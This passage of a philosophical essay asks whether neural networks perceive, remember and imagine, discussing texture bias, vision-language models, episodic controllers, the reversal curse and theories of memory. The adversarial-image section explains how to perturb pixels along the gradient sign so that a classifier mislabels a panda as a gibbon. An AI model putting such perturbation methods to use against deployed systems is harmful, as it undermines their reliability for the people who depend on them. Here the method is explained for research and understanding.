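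The design of convolutional networks was inspired by the brain. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple" cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge in one place, and "complex" cells that responded to the same edge across a range of places. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with two corresponding kinds of unit. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary pictures. Buckner reports that by 2018 various convolutional networks labelled chairs in cluttered photographs with 50 to 70% accuracy.

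Buckner treats abstraction as a matter of degree. One way of representing things is more abstract than another if it better handles the irrelevant variation that makes a given set of categories hard to tell apart. This is a clear definition of abstraction, but it does not define perception. AlphaGo's networks also recognised patterns despite rotations and small shifts, although they received Go positions in symbolic form and had no camera. If that was abstraction without perception, then perception requires more than abstraction.

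### Light, surfaces and bodies

A lump of coal in sunlight can send more light to the eye than a sheet of white paper indoors. The amount depends on two things:

light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × share that the surface reflects

If 1,000 units of light fall on a piece of coal that reflects 5% of it, the eye receives 50 units. If 50 units fall on a piece of paper that reflects 80%, the eye receives only 40. Yet the coal looks black and the paper looks white, because our visual system separates how much light falls on a surface from how much of it the surface reflects, even though it receives only the product of the two. Psychologists call this a constancy, and there are others for size, shape and distance. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that constancies distinguish perception from the mere registration of stimulation. A street lamp,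 for example, registers the amount of light that reaches it without determining where the light came from.

Constancy requires more than pooling provides. A network that ignores the size of a cat's image can recognise cats at any distance, but size constancy means recognising that a small image comes from an ordinary-sized cat far away. Networks may have some of the information they need for this. Buckner cites a study by Ha Hong and colleagues, who found that information about features such as an object's position and size was most accessible in a network's deepest layers, where one might expect it to have disappeared. But this was information about position and size in the picture, not in the space around the object. Networks can also fail badly when a familiar object appears in an unusual orientation. Firestone mentions one that labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplough.

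In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block argues that perception is picture-like in format and does not involve concepts, whereas thoughts are built from concepts and have the structure of statements. Half of a photograph of a cat shows half a cat, unlike half of the sentence "The cat is asleep". Block points out that infants a few months old already see colours in categories, though they probably have no concepts of colour, so seeing things in categories doesn't have to be a kind of thinking.

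The early layers of a convolutional network fit Block's description of perception quite well, because each number corresponds to a place in the image. The network's output, such as a probability for "cat", is more like a judgement. There may be a border between the two, but nobody has shown where it is. It is even harder to find in a transformer that turns image patches and words into the same kind of vector and then mixes them. Block's criterion is useful mainly for asking which part of a system perceives. It would be odd to call a system blind just because its states had the wrong format, if those states reliably tracked the surfaces around it.

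Alva Noë thinks perceiving takes more than receiving pictures, for any system. In *Action in Perception* (2004) he argues that seeing depends on practical knowledge of how things would look if we moved. We see only the front of a tomato but experience a whole one, because we know we would see more of it if we stepped to the side. He draws on a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, apart from sessions in a carousel. One kitten walked around and pulled another in a basket, so both received much the same visual stimulation. The kittens that rode in the basket later failed to avoid a steep drop or to put out their paws when approaching a surface.

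The experiment is good evidence that kittens must move to learn to guide their movements by sight. It is weaker evidence that the kittens that were carried saw nothing, and they soon recovered once they could walk about freely. Noë's criterion excludes a network that only labels photographs, but a robot could meet it by learning how its camera's view changes as it turns. Some recent models can also crop and enlarge parts of a picture before answering. This is a modest kind of exploration, though the picture never changes as the world would.

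### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers assumed that convolutional networks recognise a cat by assembling edges into parts and parts into a whole shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures, from 16 categories of object, using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a meaningless pattern to limit further processing, and then chose one of the categories. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, classified the same pictures.

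The researchers then looked only at answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

But the preference for texture depended on the images used in training. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, and it chose the shape 81% of the time. In ordinary photographs, texture is a very good clue. A network that could use only patches of nine by nine pixels, too small to contain most shapes, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of them. When a network of the same design was trained and tested on repainted photographs, the figure was 10%.

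Models that learn from both pictures and words tend to rely more on shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the conflicting pictures to a range of these models as multiple-choice questions, and the models chose the shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time. The only models the researchers knew of that had reached the human level were classifiers built from image generators. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image networks still relied mostly on texture, but networks trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape.

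It is less clear what these scores measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified on average 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the conflicting pictures when choosing from their usual 1,000 labels, but 20% and 30% when choosing only from the test's own categories. On these averages, shape accounts for 16% of the matching answers in the first case and 40% in the second, though the networks and pictures are the same.

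The human score has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify shapes and textures in pictures of this kind. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the participants scored 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Some people in the original experiment may therefore have chosen the cat because they could not tell what its skin was meant to be. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between people and networks, since people also did much better at recognising silhouettes and outlines, which have little or no texture. However, Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that networks trained on photographs cope badly with any unfamiliar style of picture.

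Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour instead of putting them in conflict, and measured how much people and networks depended on each. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, which might include the outline of an ear, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

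Despite its title, this paper partly agrees with the original one. Both suggest that the older networks relied more on small details than on an object's overall form. Such networks can still abstract, because a pointed ear is a general feature found in many places and on many cats. They do less well by Burge's criterion, since shape constancy means recognising that a whole object has kept its form while its image has changed. But relying on texture does not rule out perception, since a tailor who recognises tweed by its weave still sees the tweed.

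### Pandas, gibbons and useful patterns

One network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the photograph was altered imperceptibly, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Pictures designed to mislead a network in this way are called adversarial images.

One way to make them is to turn the training method around. Training calculates how the error E would change if a weight changed. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how E would change if a pixel value x changed, then moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that makes the error larger:

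new x = old x + ε × sign(∂E/∂x)

ε is small enough that the change is invisible, and "sign" means that only the direction matters. A small photograph contains about 150,000 such values, so tiny effects add up. If each change lowered the network's score for "panda" by 0.0001, together they would lower it by 15.

Other adversarial images look like nothing to us, but networks confidently label them as an armadillo or a crossword puzzle. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people such images with a list of labels and found that they could guess with high accuracy which label a machine had chosen. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks' labels seem bizarre partly because a network has to choose a label from its list, while a person can say that a picture doesn't show anything.

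Buckner adds that an inkblot can look like a duck without looking as if it is one. Young children and chimpanzees find this distinction difficult, and nobody had trained the networks to make it. This is a plausible defence of many of the networks' answers to meaningless pictures, although guessing from a list is much easier than naming a picture unaided. It doesn't justify labelling the panda a gibbon, because the panda doesn't look even slightly like a gibbon to us.

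Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that networks may be responding to something real in such cases. They altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, for instance taking a dog for a cat, and then trained a second network on those pictures with the wrong labels. The second network had never seen a correctly labelled picture, but it classified ordinary photographs reliably. It must have learned from faint patterns that go with real cats and that people do not notice. In another experiment, the researchers removed such patterns from the training pictures, and the resulting networks were harder to mislead but less accurate. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the results reveal "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

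Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels, so its knowledge could have leaked to the second through the choice of wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the faint patterns could have carried that knowledge. Their reply seems right, so it is too simple to call every such answer a blunder.

Buckner suggests that some of the patterns may be artefacts, which are regular effects of the way an instrument interacts with the world, so he doesn't conclude that the networks simply see more than we do. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, though the horn hasn't changed. A listener who doesn't know about this effect may think the horn has changed, but a meteorologist who understands it can use it to measure the speed of an approaching storm. Similarly, a pattern might help a network predict labels without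 being a feature of pandas or gibbons. Buckner thinks we need to learn where these patterns come from before we trust or discard them. The same adversarial image often misleads networks with different designs and training data, which counts against the idea that the patterns are accidents of one network. But those networks may all process pictures in similar ways, so they could share an artefact.

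Whatever their origin, such images pose a difficulty for the view that these networks meet Burge's criterion. The network's answer changes completely even though the panda is the same and the stimulation has hardly changed. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that altered pictures can also mislead people who see them only briefly. But people recover when they can look longer, which a network that processes a picture only once cannot do.

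### Predicting the brain

Some researchers believe that image networks see roughly as we do because they label photographs about as accurately as people and their internal activity helps to predict brain activity. One ranking, Brain-Score, compares networks largely on how well they predict brain activity. Such a match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism if different mechanisms would also produce it. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that this is the case in vision research. Networks with very different designs and training goals predict the data about equally well. Some of their critics have even noticed that networks that recognise objects better have recently tended to do worse on Brain-Score.

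Bowers and colleagues think that a good model should explain what controlled experiments have revealed about human sight. We see sharply and in colour only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, and our eyes move about three times a second, yet we seem to see a wide, steady scene. We also recognise objects by how their parts fit together. A bucket and a mug may each consist of a cylinder and a handle, but the handle is in a different place on each. Bowers and colleagues report that current networks do not represent objects this way, even when researchers explicitly train them to.

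Many vision scientists replied. Felix Wichmann and colleagues saw no evidence that future networks would be unable to overcome at least some of these failures, and mentioned a transformer, trained on four billion images, that did much better in comparisons with human behaviour. Others recommended training networks on images closer to what people actually see, or on tasks such as guiding a hand. Michael Spratling argued that a model of vision should at least process images, which many older psychological models cannot.

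Bowers and colleagues answer that they never proposed abandoning networks. They want researchers to keep using other models as well, including JIM, a neural network from 1992 that recognises only simple line drawings but accounts for our sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. This seems reasonable, because a model can explain one aspect of vision without being able to label a photograph. But their critics are right that the failures of networks trained on ImageNet are weak evidence of what other networks could do.

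The dispute is about whether networks are good models of *human* vision. Even if Bowers and colleagues are right that they are not, a network might still perceive in some other way. Bees have very different eyes and brains from ours, but we don't conclude that they can't see.

### Seeing and reporting

In many models that take images and text, an image network called an encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model uses these together with the words of a question to produce an answer. A wrong answer may occur because the encoder left out relevant information about the picture, or because the language model failed to use information the encoder supplied.

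Gavrikov and colleagues found signs of the second problem in their pictures of conflicting shapes and textures. The encoders' vectors contained information about both, but the language model tended to suppress one of them. Changing only the wording of the question raised one model's share of shape answers from 49% to 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. The complete models also identified the shape or texture less often than their encoders did alone. When the researchers asked for captions, some models scored lower because their descriptions were too general to name any of the objects. The score for shape therefore depends on how a model answers questions as well as how it processes pictures.

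Optical illusions show the problem clearly, because a model that has read about the Müller-Lyer illusion can say that its two lines are equal without comparing them. In 2024 Ullman, who had earlier tested models with a transparent bag of popcorn, gave models pictures that resembled well-known illusions but contained none, such as circles that look different in size because they are. Many of the models treated them as illusions. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues found the same tendency in counting. When they showed models an animal with an extra leg or a well-known logo with an extra stripe, the models usually gave the familiar number.

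The two lines still look unequal to people who know that they are equal. The models' error was almost the reverse, since what they had learned about illusions seems to have replaced what was in the picture. By Block's criterion, this looks more like a fault in thought than in perception, provided the encoder registered the difference in size.

In 2025, Stephanie Fu and colleagues checked this for other visual tasks, including judging depth. They compared answers read directly from the encoders' vectors with the answers of the complete models. The complete models did far worse, often close to chance, and the researchers traced the problem mainly to language models that failed to use the visual information available to them. Other errors could have a different cause. If an encoder gives the same vectors for circles that touch and circles that almost touch, no language model could tell them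 apart, and the failure would be one of perception.

People can also see more than they report. Some correctly classify objects that they deny having seen, and some patients who cannot identify an object can still reach out and pick it up properly. A wrong answer in words is therefore poor evidence that a system has not perceived something. But finding information about something in an encoder isn't enough to show that the system has perceived it, because the system also has to use that information. A photograph, which perceives nothing, also contains information about depth that a suitable program can extract.

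A better test with the five-legged dog would let the model respond in several ways. Researchers could ask it to mark each leg, crop the picture around the extra one, or say which of two dogs is unusual. If it marked five legs and then answered "four", the error would be in its report. If it failed at every task, and no classifier could find the fifth leg in the encoder's vectors either, it would be fair to say that the model had not seen the leg. Newer models may answer "five", but researchers would then need to use a different animal, because pictures of five-legged dogs may now be in the training data.

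## Memory

A model that answers "five" because its training data contained pictures of five-legged dogs has stored something from those pictures, but it doesn't necessarily remember them. A diary can store a record of its owner's first day at school, but it doesn't remember that day. Storing information only requires holding it in a form that can be read later. Remembering also involves finding the right information when it is needed and using it. People can store something without being able to remember it. Someone who can't think of a neighbour's name may recognise it as soon as she hears it, so her brain must have stored it.

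Everyday talk of memory covers several related ideas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Psychologists distinguish at least four kinds:

- Working memory holds a little information for the task in hand, such as a phone number while one dials it.
- Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, such as the capital of France, usually without any memory of learning them.
- Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past.
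- Procedural memory is the retention of skills, such as riding a bicycle.

Different kinds of memory can fail separately. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner later had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He got better at it over several days, although he never recalled having done it before. A network might likewise have one kind of memory and lack another. Philosophers have argued most about episodic memory, because it is hard to say what remembering an event adds to having accurate information about it.

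### Remembering, relearning and making things up

In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed that remembering an event requires a particular kind of causal connection to one's experience of it. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory*, explain the theory with the example of Roger, who once went to a magic show. He remembers the show if he meets these conditions:

1. He now represents the show with some accuracy.
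2. He experienced it when it took place.
3. His experience helped to cause his present representation. Suppose Roger loses his memory in an accident and then makes up a story that happens to match the show in every detail. He is only imagining it.
4. The experience had this effect through a memory trace, a state that it produced in him and that is active when he represents the show. Suppose he told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane told him about it afterwards. The show is then a cause of what Roger says, but he has relearned it.
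5. The trace supplies the content. Suppose a hypnotist at the show left Roger so suggestible that he accepts whatever Lane tells him. The show did produce a state in him, but the details come from Lane.

Martin and Deutscher thought that a memory trace must be a "structural analogue" of the experience, as the grooves of a record correspond to the music. The match need not be perfect. On the view Deutscher describes in *Memory* (2017), we remember an event only to the extent that we retain an analogue of some aspect of it. Many philosophers now drop this requirement because they think scientists should find out what form traces take. Someone who needs a reminder can still be remembering, provided that a trace also contributes.

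In Martin and Deutscher's theory, the trace determines which event Roger is remembering, so each trace must come from only one event. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, calls such traces "monogamous" and reports that many memory researchers now believe in "promiscuous" ones, which are shared between events. The brain may use the same trace to remember many different breakfasts, just as a theatre company uses the same set for every kitchen scene. A network's weights are an extreme case, since thousands of training examples may have adjusted the same weight.

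Kourken Michaelian drops the causal condition. He thinks remembering is a kind of imagining, done by a system in the brain that also constructs possible futures. Somebody remembers an event from her own past if this system is working reliably and represents the event accurately. His view fits the evidence that people reconstruct the past instead of replaying it. But it also seems to imply that Roger remembers the show if Lane's stories enable his system to represent it accurately. Michaelian struggled to avoid this result and later accepted that we should not distinguish remembering from relearning.

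His view also raises the question of whether episodic memory is a distinct capacity. *Eliminating episodic memory* (2024) defends the idea that it is by surveying evidence of mechanisms that specialise in memory. Langland-Hassan suggests, as a compromise, that remembering is a process rather like inference, which combines shared traces with other cues. An event can then help cause a memory even if no trace belongs to that event alone.

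The psychologist Endel Tulving held that remembering an event requires awareness of oneself as having lived through it, which he called "autonoetic" consciousness. Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols describe a patient, RB, who could retrieve information from his past experiences but had no sense that the memories were his. RB seems to meet Martin and Deutscher's conditions, but Klein denies that he genuinely remembered. Tulving's requirement is partly functional, since the system must represent the event as something that happened to it. Researchers could look for such a representation in a network, but they have no agreed way to look for the feeling of reliving an event.

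### Ibn Sina's two stores

Ibn Sina was more interested in how a mind could store what matters to it than in what separates memory from imagination. His account, which Kenny translates in *Ibn-Sīnā and Thomas Aquinas on the Inner Senses*, uses the example of a sheep that sees a wolf. The sheep's eyes supply a shape and a colour, which Ibn Sina calls a form. A separate faculty, estimation, detects the wolf's hostility, which eyes cannot see and which he calls a significance. Forms are stored at the front of the brain and significances at the back, and he supports these locations by describing the effects of injuries to each part.

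To retrieve a lost memory, a person uses one store to search the other. A man who has forgotten why he avoids a certain street can go through his images of it until one of them, perhaps of a dog, reminds him of the danger. He can also start with the danger and search for the image. Ibn Sina thought that only humans do this deliberately, because other animals do not realise that they have forgotten anything.

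Buckner likes that each stage in Ibn Sina's account makes information more abstract, though according to the *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, he concedes that Ibn Sina was wrong about the brain. Buckner's main example of memory in machines is the episodic controller, a program that stores what a situation was like together with how well an action turned out there, a little like the way a sheep stores a wolf's appearance together with its hostility.

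Ibn Sina thought that a moist brain takes impressions easily and soon loses them, while a dry brain learns slowly but forgets little. His chemistry was mistaken, but artificial networks face a similar trade-off. If each correction changes the weights a lot, a network learns quickly but overwrites what it learned before, whereas small corrections require a great many examples.

### Why a network needs more than one store

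In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two. As it learned the new sums, it lost the old ones. This is called catastrophic interference, and a network with only two weights can show how it happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. In task A the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right output is 1. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right output is 0.

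| Training so far | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B in turn, many times | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on task B damages the network's performance on task A because both tasks use the weight w₁. Some settings of the weights solve both tasks, but the network finds them only if training continues to include examples of A.

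People seldom forget how to add one when they learn to add two. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained this with the theory of complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly records particular experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns general patterns. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays its records, so the neocortex can learn from recent experiences mixed with older ones. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland add that replay need not match how often things happened. An animal that found food only once could replay that occasion many times.

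DeepMind's Atari system, called DQN, uses a simple form of replay. It learns to estimate Q(s, a), the future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. If the action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the basic rule for correcting the estimate is:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the action earns 1 point and the best next action is worth 5. If γ is 0.9, the estimate based on this new experience is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If α is 0.1, the old estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 5.5, which gives 2.35. In DQN a network produces these estimates, so each correction changes weights that also affect its estimates for other situations.

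Successive moments in a game are very similar, and learning from them in order would risk interference, so DQN stores its recent moves and trains on random samples of them, a process called replay. In Breakout, where the player destroys a wall of bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle, DQN learned to knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it. When Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, who built DQN, removed replay, its Breakout score fell from about 317 to about 10.

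However, DQN uses its store only for training. If its designers deleted every stored move afterward, it would play just as well. So when it sends the ball through the tunnel, it is using a skill it has acquired, not remembering a particular game. Such a skill is closer to procedural memory.

### Acting on a single success

An episodic controller consults its store while it plays. In a version that Charles Blundell and colleagues described in 2016, the program records the highest total reward that has ever followed each action in each situation. If it meets the same situation again, it normally repeats the action with the best record. In a new situation it estimates the value of each action by averaging the records of the k most similar situations:

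estimated Q(s, a) = [Q(s₁, a) + Q(s₂, a) + … + Q(sₖ, a)] ÷ k

The episodic controller can change what it does next after a single success. Boyle and Blomkvist report in *Elements of Episodic Memory* that the program learned to find rewards in a three-dimensional environment where they were so rare that none of the rival programs learned a useful strategy. But it can get stuck repeating an early success when something better is available. A later episodic controller learned faster than its rivals on 57 Atari games, until a program that used replay overtook it.

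An episodic controller may fit Martin and Deutscher's theory better than people do in some respects. A record can come from a single occasion, and it directly causes the program to repeat what it did then. But the simplest records contain hardly any information about the event. A record such as "Going left here was worth 40 points" does not represent anything as having happened, and an average of several such records is even further from doing so.

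Boyle and Blomkvist recommend the term "event memory" for systems that explicitly combine several details of a past event, whether or not they represent it as past or as their own. They note that engineers call their programs' memory "episodic", while many biologists call animals' memory only "episodic-like". This difference in wording wrongly suggests that the evidence for episodic memory is better in programs than in animals. Their term is a sensible correction, though even it seems too strong for a memory that is just a list of scores.

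Some systems use stored information about past events to solve complex tasks. The humanoid robot iCub had to build the tallest possible tower from blocks of various shapes. It had previously encountered each shape with only one other, so it had to combine information from separate episodes. Another program had to fetch a key, collect some small rewards, open a door with the key to see a coloured square, collect more rewards and then press the button of the same colour. It succeeded reliably by storing compressed records of events and raising the value it assigned to earlier actions that later proved useful.

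Boyle and Blomkvist compare such tasks with Tulving's "spoon test", in which a child or an ape must pick up a tool and carry it to where it will be useful later. If passing is evidence of episodic memory in an ape, it should also be some evidence of it in a program. Passing does not show that either the ape or the program relives the past.

These programs also don't show how human memory works. Boyle and Blomkvist warn that they often differ from their rivals in more than their memory. DQN, for instance, limits every reward to between −1 and 1, while the later episodic controller records the true amounts, which partly explains why it found some strategies that DQN missed. Researchers can isolate the contribution of memory by removing it from an otherwise unchanged program, as Mnih and colleagues did with replay, but they more often compare whole programs.

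The programs can suggest hypotheses about episodic memory. One is that it helps animals plan even when they do not imagine the future. Another is that it evolved partly because it lets them learn fast in unfamiliar places where rewards are rare. *Experience replay algorithms and the function of episodic memory* (Boyle, 2024) likewise treats replay programs as idealised models that may show what episodic memory is for.

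### Three stores in a language model

Language models also have more than one store. Training leaves knowledge in the weights, though McClelland and Botvinick, in *Deep Learning*, caution that this may not be what we usually mean when we say that a person knows something. This knowledge most resembles semantic memory, because a model can name the capital of France without any record of where it learned this. The context, which is the text the model is currently working on, serves as a working memory. It can hold a whole novel word for word, whereas people can keep only a few items in mind. A harness may also save notes outside the model and put them back into the context later. These notes are the best candidates for episodic memory, because they can record a particular conversation.

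A model can fail to use a sentence it learned in training to answer a question that it could answer if the same sentence were in its context. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. They could answer such reversed questions when the original sentence was in the context. The researchers also found that GPT-4 correctly named a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

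A likely reason is that training on the sentence makes the title more probable after the name, but does little to make the name more probable after the title. If the sentence is in the context, the model can use it in either direction. The model trained on Hawthorne has stored the connection, since it can give the title when prompted with the name, but it fails to retrieve the name from the title. It has learned something closer to a habit of continuing a text than to a fact it can use for any purpose. People have habits like this too, and most would struggle to recite the alphabet backwards, but someone who knew that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* could normally say who composed it.

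In *Latent learning* (2025), Andrew Lampinen, McClelland and colleagues argue that episodic memory helps with this problem. When they gave models a way to bring relevant training examples back into the context, the models answered many questions that they could not answer from their weights. So a store of particular examples protects old knowledge from interference and also lets a system use those examples for purposes it was not trained for. But the retrieval method was guaranteed to supply a relevant example, and a model that had to search for itself might not find one.

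### A recited speech and a saved note

Suppose one model recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, which was in its training data. Another model helped Mary plan a holiday last week and saved a note that she gets seasick. Today the software around the model puts this note into its context, and the model advises her against taking the ferry.

The first model has memorised the speech in the functional sense, as a schoolchild memorises a poem. But its recital is not episodic remembering under any of the theories, because it represents Lincoln's words and not an occasion when the model encountered them. Michaelian's theory, for example, requires a representation of an event from one's own past. If someone asks the model when it first read the speech, any date it gives is probably invented.

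Martin and Deutscher would also require the model to have experienced the occasion, so it matters whether training counts as a past experience. In a thin functional sense it does, because the network processed the speech and its weights changed as a result. But nothing in ordinary training requires a network to represent itself as reading something on a particular occasion. A famous speech also appears in many documents, whose effects on the weights blend together. The closest human comparison is perhaps a toddler's exposure to language, which shapes her permanently but leaves her with hardly any episodes to recall. If, on a stricter view, every experience is conscious, then training was an experience only if the network was conscious at the time, and its ability to recite the speech is no evidence either way.

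The saved note is harder to judge. If we consider only the model, the note has the same role as Lane. The weights haven't changed since before last week's conversation, so the model retained nothing from it and has relearned that Mary gets seasick. But the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory if he relies on it constantly. If the note is likewise part of the system, last week's conversation produced a state in that system that is active today.

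A defender of the causal theory could object that the note is still testimony. Langland-Hassan thinks Martin and Deutscher probably wanted all the links between experience and memory to be states of the same kind, so that a memory could not pass into Lane's head and back. But the difference between a trace and a text is less clear in a language model, because its working memory consists of text. If the harness had saved the whole conversation and reloaded it, the model would compute practically the same internal states as when the conversation stopped, whereas Mary could not recover last week's state of mind by reading a transcript. For the model, a complete transcript is therefore much more like a trace than a short note is.

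Michaelian's theory is more favourable to the idea that the model remembers, because it does not exclude relearning. To advise Mary against the ferry, the model needs only a fact about her, not a memory of an event. But if she asks what they discussed last week and the model gives an accurate account, it may count as remembering. That depends on whether its note-taking is reliable and whether assembling an account from notes is similar enough to what the brain's constructive system does.

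Tulving would accept neither case without evidence of awareness. Swapping two assistants' notes would be a good test of the functional part of his demand. If each assistant then described the other's conversations as its own, its use of "I" would show only that the notes were written in the first person. Unlike RB, who had the information without the sense that it was his, these assistants would claim experiences they never had.

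A robot might do better, because it could compare its notes with what its own body and sensors have recorded. In *Synthesizing the temporal self*, Prescott and Dominey (2024) see progress towards robots with autobiographical memory and a "narrative self", especially in designs that include language. But a robot's ability to tell stories about itself is not enough unless the stories depend on what actually happened to it.

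### Models that go on learning

The argument about notes depends on a model's weights staying fixed while people use it. They usually still do, but some recent designs let them change. In *Titans* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google describe a network with a memory module whose weights change as it reads. Surprising input changes them more, and older information gradually fades. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues trained a model to rewrite new passages as study material and then update its weights on the result. It answered 47% of questions about a passage correctly without having the passage in its context, compared with 33.5% after training on the original passage alone. But as it updated its weights on one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

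Such systems weaken the objection that a model can only relearn its past, because an encounter leaves a lasting change inside the network. They also bring back the problems of interference and promiscuous traces, since later encounters change the same weights. Engineers could test whether last week's conversation with Mary left its own trace by deleting the notes and asking about the ferry again. They would also need to ask a copy of the model that had not been through that conversation, because many people get seasick and the advice might be a good guess.

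## Imagination

An assistant that advises Mary against taking the ferry may have kept a record of her seasickness. It may also have worked out that if she boarded, the boat would roll, she would feel ill, and she would lose a day of her holiday. That would take something like imagination, since the crossing has not happened and may never happen.

Philosophers use "imagination" for at least three things. Mental imagery is like perceiving something that is absent, as when someone pictures a bell. Supposition means treating something as true to see what follows. A mathematician can suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive a contradiction, although nobody could picture such a number. Constructive imagination puts familiar ideas together in new ways. Hume had never seen the New Jerusalem, but he could imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls because he knew what cities,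 gold and rubies look like.

Somebody in a furniture shop who wonders whether a sofa will go through her front door may do all three at once. Her case suggests four criteria:

- Independence from present input: she represents the sofa in her doorway while it is still in the shop.
- Novel combination: she has seen the sofa and the doorway, but never one stuck in the other.
- Use in choice: what she pictures affects whether she buys the sofa.
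- Separation from belief: she does not come to think that the sofa is already blocking her hall.

Few of these four criteria are necessary for imagination. A daydream about winning the lottery may influence no choice, and people can picture their own kitchens exactly as they are. The first criterion is also not sufficient on its own. Sridhar Mahadevan's *Imagination Machines* cites a definition of imagination as the capacity to "mentally transcend time, place, and/or circumstance", but memory transcends time too, although Michaelian considers memory a kind of imagining. The more of the criteria a system meets, the stronger the case that it imagines.

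The fourth criterion may not require a special mental state for holding a thought without believing it. In *Explaining Imagination* (2020), Peter Langland-Hassan thinks that imagining consists of ordinary beliefs, desires and intentions. The shopper, for example, believes that if she turned the sofa on its end, its legs would catch. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone believes that it is a banana, knows how people use telephones, and intends to treat the banana like one. If he is right, a machine doesn't need a special state either, but it does need to work out what would happen if things were different, without acting as if they already were.

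Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests a shortcut. If every genuinely creative product comes from imagination, then anything that makes one must imagine. He cites a study in which GPT-4's best results on a standard test of creative thinking equalled or beat those of the best of 24 students. However, the shortcut means inferring the process from the product. Block's machine could print a wonderful poem, and Langland-Hassan would rightly credit the poem to the programmers who wrote it. Even with the shortcut, then, we need to know how a system produced a poem before we can call the system creative.

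### Hume's faculty and Fodor's two problems

Hume held that one idea leads to another through resemblance, closeness in time or place, and cause and effect. A portrait, for example, makes us think of the person it resembles. He thought the imagination moves between ideas and recombines them. He distinguished believing from imagining by saying that an idea we believe is more forceful and lively. This is not a good test, because a daydream can be much livelier than a belief about an everyday matter.

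In *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes two problems that Fodor raised for this account in *Hume Variations* (2003). The first is how an idea produces the right next idea. Suppose a dog has often heard a bell just before a meal, and now the sound of a bell makes it think of food. Nothing in its present idea of a bell records those earlier meals, so its imagination could not select the next idea from the content of that one alone. A label on the idea listing its past companions would itself need explaining.

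The second problem is how ideas combine, so that the meaning of a whole thought depends on its parts and their arrangement. Fodor had already used this problem against neural networks in 1988, in an argument with Pylyshyn about "systematicity":

1. Human thoughts come in families: anyone who can think that Sam trusts Mary can also think the reverse.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
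3. The explanation is easy if thoughts are built from parts, as Fodor believed, because these two have the same parts.
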